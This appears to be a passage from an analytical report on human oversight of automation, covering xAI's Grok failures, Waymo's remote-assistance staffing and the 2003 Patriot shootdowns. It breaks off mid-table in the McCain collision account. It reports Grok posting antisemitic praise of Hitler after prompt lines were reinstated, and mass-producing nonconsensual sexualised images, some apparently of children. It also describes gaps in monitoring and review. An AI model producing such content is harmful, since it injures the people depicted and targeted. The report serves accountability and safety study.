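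Platformer quoted xAI's promises to add checks that would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler.

According to xAI, the problem began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to code upstream of Grok's replies restored instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. Engineers then experimented with the wording, including by removing parts of it, to find which lines had caused the problem. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines they identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically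 correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the change had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including those with extremist views.

xAI had kept its promise to publish at least in part, since some of Grok's instructions were public by July. It did not help much. Over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line to those public instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Anyone could read it, and it went live all the same. The lines that xAI later blamed came in through the code, so a reader of the published prompt would probably not have known they were back. Publication lets outsiders catch a bad instruction after it has taken effect, as they did in February,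 when Grok's prompts were already open to users.

It is not publicly known what xAI built to stop employees from skipping review. Even if every edit to the prompt had been reviewed, the July failure could still have happened, because the old instructions returned through a change to other code. xAI needed to check the complete text that the model receives, whatever its source, and to run a trial on a few hundred typical posts before release. Such a trial was feasible, since within days of the failure xAI's engineers were able to test individual lines to see how each affected Grok's replies.

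xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed before it disabled the account. It is unclear whether the promised monitoring team existed by then. Monitors could not have prevented the failure, but they could have ended it sooner if they had permission to switch Grok off themselves. Under the rule OpenAI adopted a year later for its most serious alarms, they would have had 30 minutes to show the alarm was false.

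The July failure may also have involved lost knowledge. Somebody at xAI stopped using those three lines but left them in the code, and an engineer who had been there at the time might have remembered them. xAI has not said whether the person who made the update was new. If the company had already deleted the lines, it would not have mattered whether that person was new. xAI says it has since deleted them.

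### A safety team of two or three

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to two anonymous sources whom Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The team's task was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, so checking prompt edits may not have been its job at all.

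Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, gave almost the same number under his own name. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that he told the New York City Council in October 2026 that three of about 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. The two accounts support each other, though an outsider can't tell whether the Post's sources are independent of Kim.

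Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Three people cannot do this, so the monitoring team that xAI promised in May had to consist of other people. In the same month, xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a final version of its safety framework, according to Platformer. Either a shortage of staff or a lack of interest could explain the missed deadline.

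A few senior leaders shared the rest of the responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph of a real person. Users made Grok undress women in pictures without the women's consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to a press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the group based the figure for children on 101 such images found in a random sample. Sampling error alone could make that figure about a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised.

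Grok's safeguards were already failing about half a year before the safety leaders left in December, so their departures cannot have caused the problem, though they may have slowed xAI's response. A person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, one post about the practice got more than 27 million views.

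Poor communication between teams did contribute, according to two of the Post's sources. Safety staff at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns, although the two companies had merged in March. They also knew that X's filters were unsuited to the task, because the filters found child abuse material by matching it against a database of known illegal images, and a newly edited picture would have no match there. X released the feature even though, according to two sources, these teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities.

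### Decisions from above

Much of the evidence that xAI's leaders wanted looser limits comes from anonymous former employees, but some comes from documents. The Post obtained a waiver asking staff who worked on Grok's training data to accept exposure to sexual and violent content. Three sources said xAI had at first told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two said this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. Two of the sources also said Musk spent much of that period at xAI's offices, pressing staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions.

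Musk has defended part of this policy, saying that Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States when users switched on adult settings. He also said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it refuses illegal requests, and that xAI fixes the fault immediately when users trick it. X then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal, and that the same limit would follow in the Grok app. The Post found that American users of the app could still make such images after the announcement.

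Leadership is therefore the best-supported explanation for the image scandal, but not for the prompt failures. In July 2025 xAI deliberately told Grok to be less politically correct, but nothing suggests that anyone wanted it to praise Hitler, and the company switched Grok off and apologised. The February and May edits may have suited somebody's politics, but they went live because xAI's checks did not stop them.

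More safety staff could have tested the image tools more thoroughly and given X's teams someone to call, but they could not have overruled a decision to release the feature. Management chose the size of the safety team, so "too few people" and "leaders had other priorities" are partly the same explanation. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting for its safety team and advertised for a manager to deal with law enforcement.

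By February 2026 xAI had also lost six of its 12 founders, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. Five of the 11 still there at the start of 2025 left within about a year, a turnover of 45%. Babuschkin, who had explained the February edit, left in August 2025. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left in February 2026. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees told The Verge that many colleagues were disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. One said xAI had "zero safety whatsoever", which is an exaggeration if even two people there worked on safety.

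### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and soon held a leading position. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that Grok lacked safeguards, including against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that Ba rejected his proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim has a financial stake in the case, since he is seeking damages and says he forfeited shares when he lost his job, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He is now president of the Center for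 AI Safety, a non-profit.

Accounts differ on whether Musk personally chose looser limits. Kim says in his complaint that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. The former employee who complained of "zero safety" told The Verge that Musk pushed for a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. Both accounts could be true if Musk worried about weapons but not about offensive or sexual content. In either case, someone senior to the safety staff made the decision. By his account, Kim had been raising the danger of biological weapons since January 2025, and the man who turned him down was in charge of safety, so Kim was not a newcomer who didn't know whom to ask.

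Kim repeated his allegations under questioning at the council hearing on October 16, 2026. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he said his boss had told him that AI safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that he also said the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and sent a witness only after the council issued a subpoena. The witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government affairs, testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. His lawsuit had been in the news since June, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she did not believe Castillo Madrid.

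Menin also said that Grok had produced a sexualised image of her within seconds that day. World Journal's *Grok易生成性化影像？* reports that her team used the ordinary version, not the adult mode. One trial can't show how often the safeguards fail, but they had failed again nine months after the scandal. Castillo Madrid replied that the company bans such images, has strict controls and keeps closing loopholes. By then SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion and some federal agencies, including the Pentagon, were using Grok, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. The company could clearly afford a larger safety team than it had in 2025, but Castillo Madrid could not tell the council how many people now worked full-time on safety.

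## Robotaxi remote assistance: training and staffing a growing fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published how many people assist its cars remotely, whereas SpaceX's witness could not tell New York's council how many people worked on Grok's safety. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43. Waymo also decides in advance which kinds of question each agent may answer, and its software enforces those limits. Even so, the agents fell far behind during a blackout in December 2025, and about three weeks later one of them gave a wrong answer that sent a car past a stopped school bus.

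Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven self-driving companies questions about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The companies were answering a critic, so they had a strong incentive to present their training favorably.

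### How a car gets advice

Waymo's software does all the driving. When it can't interpret a scene with confidence, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent. It sometimes does this as an extra check even when it could safely continue. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car or made a mess in it. Harder ones may require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

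Waymo's systems send each question to a free agent certified for that type of request. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the agent replies, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. When an agent replies, the exchange takes seconds on average. The car then compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and it can follow the advice, wait or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path and the car waited for a cyclist to move out of the way before taking it.

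After handling a request, the agent returns to a common pool, and the next request may come from a different car. Nobody watches one vehicle for a whole trip. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's vice president of operations, a former Navy pilot, therefore rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

Agents only advise the car, with one exception. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph to get it onto the shoulder. By February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training, so agents can only stay in practice through training.

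### Certification by task

Applicants need a driving licence and five years of clean driving, and must pass tests for drugs, colour vision and spatial recognition. New hires attend lectures on how the software works, watch experienced agents, and practise on simulations that replay real events. They then work on the live system under supervision. An instructor evaluates them at each level, and they must pass a separate test for each type of request before answering it alone.

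A Waymo agent's account gives access only to the tools the agent is certified to use, and agents can't get into the system that stores the certification records. A new agent who doesn't know the limits of the job therefore still can't exceed them. At xAI in February 2025, by contrast, a new hire could change Grok's prompt without asking anyone, because asking was only a custom.

Every agent must also recertify every six months. Waymo says it suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent completes remedial training. The most senior agents form an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. All of its members work in the United States. About half of all agents work in the Philippines, where Waymo uses outside contractors that it supervises.

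Other companies described similar training, but their shifts and checks differ.

| Company | Before live work | Shifts | Checks on working staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Simulation, supervised live work, a test for each request type | Nine hours, overlapping by one hour | Sampled cases, monthly coaching, recertification every six months |
| Tesla | Classroom and driving practice, simulated cases, approval by a team lead | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Weekly audits of selected sessions; coaching off duty for gaps in knowledge |
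| Zoox | Training that it says meets California's rules, with more when tools or service areas change | Regular breaks; no hours given | Live supervision, regular tests and audits |
| Aurora (lorries) | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12 hours, three or four days a week | Recorded sessions; safety analysis if a crash occurs during one |

As a last resort, Tesla's operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. This is more dangerous than what the other companies' operators can do, and it makes practice behind the wheel more relevant for them. It seems hard to stay attentive through Aurora's 12-hour shifts, though the company runs a fatigue programme and lets staff report tiredness without punishment. May Mobility, a smaller company, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

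Waymo's shifts overlap by an hour, which would leave time for a handover. Ordinary agents have little to pass on because each request lasts seconds, but an Event Response Team member may still be handling a collision when the shift ends. Waymo did not describe how the team hands over such cases.

None of the four companies in the table told Markey how long training takes or how many agents leave each year. Motional, another of the seven, said its training takes about 60 days. If Waymo's takes as long, agents hired in response to a surge in demand would not be ready for about two months.

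Zoox came closest to describing a minimum staffing level. It monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, will "reduce robotaxi availability", bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Waymo wrote that it forecasts requests by city and time of day so that enough people are on duty, and that another centre takes over if one fails. But a forecast based on ordinary days is of little use in a citywide emergency.

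### Why someone has to look at the recordings

All these companies keep records of what their remote staff do. An earlier fatal crash showed that such records do little good if managers don't use them.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to do so because she was looking at her phone.

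The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Uber could have reviewed their behavior afterwards but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. The NTSB found that this made the poor oversight worse, since a second operator might have noticed a colleague looking at a phone. The board also listed as a contributing factor Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

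Waymo's agents respond to specific questions, so they don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. That removes much of the danger that Uber's operator faced. But an agent who answers hundreds of easy questions can still become careless, so somebody has to check the answers. Waymo says it checks a sample, and in 2025 it also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme, including a multi-day visit to one centre. The auditors confirmed that Waymo followed an industry code of practice for remote assistance. Waymo announced the audit in November, about a month before the blackout. Its description of the audit covers training and daily operations but does not mention a test of how the programme handles thousands of simultaneous requests.

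### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on December 20. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that the signal was out. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but their requests came in "a concentrated spike" that created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections and made traffic jams worse.

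San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo about this on March 2, 2026. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis*). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary, apparently because it counted each stoppage as a separate car.

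In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and move the car. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had told state regulators only that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

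The city's emergency department also had to wait. It called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached Waymo quickly by contacting an executive himself. Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline as well, so the city could not get help with stalled cars when it had the most of them.

Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current size. Asking a person to check a dark signal adds little work when the fleet has a few dozen cars, but the precaution became a hazard when hundreds of cars were in the same blackout. The rules had worked in smaller outages, which may have made them look safe. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident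 looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The mobile network may have been a bottleneck as well as the agents. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the network failed and cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account does not mention this. If many cars lost contact, more agents could not have helped them. Waymo wrote to Markey that a car without a connection can drive on until it finds a place to pull over, and CBS reports that most did.

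### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo doesn't publish how many requests its agents get or how long each takes. A made-up example can still show how quickly a backlog grows.

If all 70 agents are available and each request takes 20 seconds, together they can answer 210 requests a minute. If a blackout produces 300 requests a minute for ten minutes, 3,000 come in and the agents answer 2,100. Clearing the remaining 900 takes more than four minutes, even if no new requests arrive.

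| Invented case | Served per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 20 seconds a request | 210 | 900 | 4.3 minutes |
| The same agents need 30 seconds | 140 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |
| Only 35 have the right certificate | 105 | 1,950 | 18.6 minutes |
| 100 agents, 20 seconds | 300 | 0 | None |
| 70 agents, but cars ask half as often | 210 | 0 | None |

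Certifying agents by task keeps unqualified people from answering questions, but it also limits who can help in a surge, so a company needs enough agents certified for the questions that an emergency will produce. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 150 a minute after the surge, the agents can clear only 60 a minute from the backlog of 900, which takes 15 minutes.

A large fleet is normally easier to staff for, because cars in different places need help at different times and the peaks even out. If requests were independent, a fleet averaging 200 a minute would usually get between about 186 and 214, and almost never 300. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same request at once, and the more cars a company has in one city, the bigger the spike.

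Critics mostly wanted more staff. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It can now tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so that cars can cross dark intersections without asking. It also gave hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize the most urgent problems.

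For blackouts, Waymo's approach of sending an instruction to the whole fleet is probably better than keeping spare agents, who would sit idle nearly all year and get little practice. The instruction takes effect at once, but this only works for emergencies the company has thought of. After an earthquake, cars might meet cracked roads and fallen cables, and one instruction could not cover every situation.

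What a car does while it waits for an agent also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (Smith) for a minimum standard for a safe stop. A car that has pulled over can wait ten minutes without much harm, unlike one stopped in an intersection.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the preliminary report in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human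 drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

Here the human's advice made the car less safe, because the car had already responded correctly. A car can reject an agent's suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. But this car had requested help because its software could not confidently interpret the lights and arms, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which would put the final report in early 2027. The preliminary report doesn't give the agent's experience or certificates, or describe what the agent could see. The agent may have been careless, or the picture may have been poor. Waymo measures its agents on both accuracy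 and speed, so the agent may also have hurried and looked too briefly. Instant decertification would help with only some of these problems, and the others would need different remedies.

Remote advice doesn't explain the whole school-bus problem. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over a software defect that could make them pass buses after slowing or stopping. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on November 9, 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

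In a more serious event that month, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked by itself. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb to clear the lane, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

### Markey's criticisms and Waymo's replies

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) mainly criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it reveals little because most requests resolve themselves. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars, but judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how many requests come in and how long they take. Waymo could give regulators these numbers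 in confidence.

The senator's staff also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. The agent who made the Austin error was in Michigan, so the error doesn't support this concern, but it also doesn't show that the Philippine staff are equally good. To show that, Waymo would have to publish each centre's error rates on the same types of request.

The Philippine agents hold local driving licences, and Markey wants agents to have American ones. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. A licence is a weak test for this work because someone can pass a driving exam and still misread a camera image. A certification test that uses recorded school-bus encounters is closer to what agents do.

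The dispute over latency, the delay in sending a signal, is about a difference of only about 100 milliseconds. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. In the blackout, cars stood still for two minutes or more, over a thousand times the extra delay from using centres in the Philippines. Latency also probably doesn't explain the Austin error, because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

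Markey's staff were on firmer ground when they questioned the promise that cars would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin a car followed it.

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. Over 127 million driverless miles, it reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That record includes any crashes the agents contributed to, so their errors can't have caused many serious ones. But it measures cars and staff together, mostly on ordinary days, and leaves out other harms, such as a car delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none, while Waymo declined to answer in a public letter.

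### California's rules and a larger fleet

On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that set licensing qualifications for remote staff, along with permit and training requirements, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026). The announcement does not specify the type of licence or the content of the training. Nuro, another of the seven companies, told Markey that the DMV already reviewed its California-based assistants and added them to the company's permits. That review is a much lighter check than the individual licensing of nuclear operators.

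California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the rules, distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car information or advice, from remote drivers, who perform tasks such as steering and braking in real time. After companies complained about the earlier wording, the department changed both definitions to match the engineering standard that the industry uses, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A Tesla operator who took direct control of a car in California would probably count as a remote driver while doing so.

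The emergency provisions may be the most demanding for staffing. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. To meet the 30-second limit in a blackout, a company needs enough trained people on the hotline or a way to call them in quickly. The DMV's announcement mentions no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves and no minimum number of agents, but it says the department can restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

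Within days, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). It is unclear whether remote staff played a part in either case.

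The fleet has kept growing since February, when Waymo put it at more than 3,000 cars. In October 2026, Claims Journal cited reports of a plan to quintuple it to 20,000, which implies about 4,000 cars by then. Waymo does not appear to have updated its staffing figure since February, when it reported 70 agents.

At February's ratio, 4,000 cars would need about 93 agents on duty and 20,000 would need about 470. Staffing each post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people, so the workforce would have to grow from about 390 to nearly 2,000. Four in five agents would then have joined during the expansion, even if nobody left. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because software improvements have steadily reduced requests per mile. If requests per mile halved, about 980 people would be enough, but 60% of them would still be newcomers. The Event Response Team would be the hardest part to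 enlarge, because Waymo fills it with its most experienced agents and can't hire outsiders who already know its tools.

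## Military crews supervising automation: Patriot batteries in 2003 and the USS John S. McCain in 2017

A Waymo car sends its remote agents a question when it needs help. The crews of Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, had a harder job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because they had to notice the system's errors themselves, and in one of its modes it fires unless somebody stops it. Twice they missed an error, and Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain made the opposite mistake when they believed that their working steering had failed. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

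### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for its operators. When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a "track" and classifies it. For example, it may classify the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators add what they know from outside the system, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and apply the rules on when they may fire.

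In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, described automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence the software's decisions.

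Patriot's engineers had adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects it could misidentify, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its approach in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve every step. Hawley believes the Army came out of that war too pleased with Patriot and began to trust automatic mode without good reason.

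### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The shootings took place in March and April 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In the first, the software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot units had no general air-defence role in that war, but they were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, so the shot would have been within the rules if the classification had been right.

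Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but not fire at it until someone set a launcher back to ready.

The second shooting happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. This type of missile switches on its own seeker near its target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

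The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a routine order to prepare was also a command to fire. The arrangement was at most a few weeks old, so nobody can have had much practice with it. Hawley writes that the director either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

### Faults that better crews could not have fixed

Three airmen died in the two incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, often found too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified several shortfalls.

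One problem was with Mode IV, the radio system friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. It had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Another problem was that air-defence systems shared little information. A Patriot battery could be almost alone on the battlefield, and some had weak links even to their own battalion. An American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

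Even with more training, an operator who doubted a classification would have had few ways to check it, because the identification signals were unreliable and the faulty radios may have left nobody else to ask.

The board also criticised the way the Army used Patriot. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged enemy missiles nine times, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

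Trusting Patriot's warnings was dangerous even if the software rarely made mistakes. With about 60 batteries, there could have been up to 2.5 million occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft. Software that mistook one in a million for a missile would still produce two or three false targets. Patriot engaged only 11 targets, two of them friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes, though an operator who knew of such a low error rate might think a warning was almost certainly right. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles, the same two errors would have been 0.4% of the total. How far a crew should trust the system therefore depends on how many real enemy targets there are, and operators may have information about this that the software lacks.

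The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director should have stopped the second engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Both could be right about the facts, because the evidence may have been on the screen and the director may never have learned to recognise it. If so, a reprimand would not have helped the next director recognise it either.

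### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley's explanation of the crews' part in the shootings has five steps:

1. Automatic mode turns operators into monitors, and people are bad at watching for a rare fault. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".
2. Before the war, the Army trained crews with rote drills and treated a correctly performed drill as proof that a person was ready for operational duty. People who train this way learn to follow the machine.
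3. To judge when the machine is wrong, operators need to know how its software reaches decisions, and they need long practice on difficult and varied cases. Routine shifts don't provide that practice.
4. The Army moves people to other jobs before they have had enough of it.
5. The result is a crew that is present but adds nothing to the decision. An automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

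Hawley gives no figures for the fourth step, but some arithmetic shows how much it could matter. If people join a unit at a steady rate, each stays for *T* months, and each needs *L* months to become proficient, the proficient share is 1 − *L*/*T*. If proficiency takes 18 months, extending postings from 24 to 36 months would raise the proficient share from 25% to 50% without any change to the training course.

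The best evidence for the argument is that Hawley made it in advance. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automatic mode, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Between the paper and the war, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. This account comes from Hawley himself, though, and he cites no experiment comparing experienced and inexperienced crews facing the same false track. Tests of later Patriot software offer some indirect support, since Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

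His pessimism about people also raises a problem for his own remedy. He thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job. If the main difficulty is staying alert, longer training may achieve little. But the tactical director was alert enough to see the track and act on it. He needed to know, or remember, what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Training can teach that if it includes cases where the usual order has an unusual result. The simulations that Waymo uses to train its agents would need such cases too.

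The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. But more human control can also delay firing at real missiles. After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission, so Hawley considered Patriot out of the war from then on. There were no more missiles to stop. Before the order, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, but crews who hesitated over every track might have let some missiles through.

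By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to check the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs too soon.

### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The crew used touch screens to control steering and speed. Several stations could take control, including the helm, the lee helm beside it, and aft steering, a backup station away from the bridge. The throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts could be linked or worked separately.

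At 4:36 a.m., the commanding officer had ordered the ship into backup manual mode, which turned off the system's usual safeguard against accidental transfers of steering. A sailor at any other station could then take control from a drop-down menu. The US Navy's investigation report, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, describes the rest of the sequence.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
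|---|---|
| 5:18 | The ship is doing 20 knots. The helmsman holds 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current. |
| 5:19 | The commanding officer sees him struggling to steer and adjust speed together, and orders the lee helm to take over speed. |
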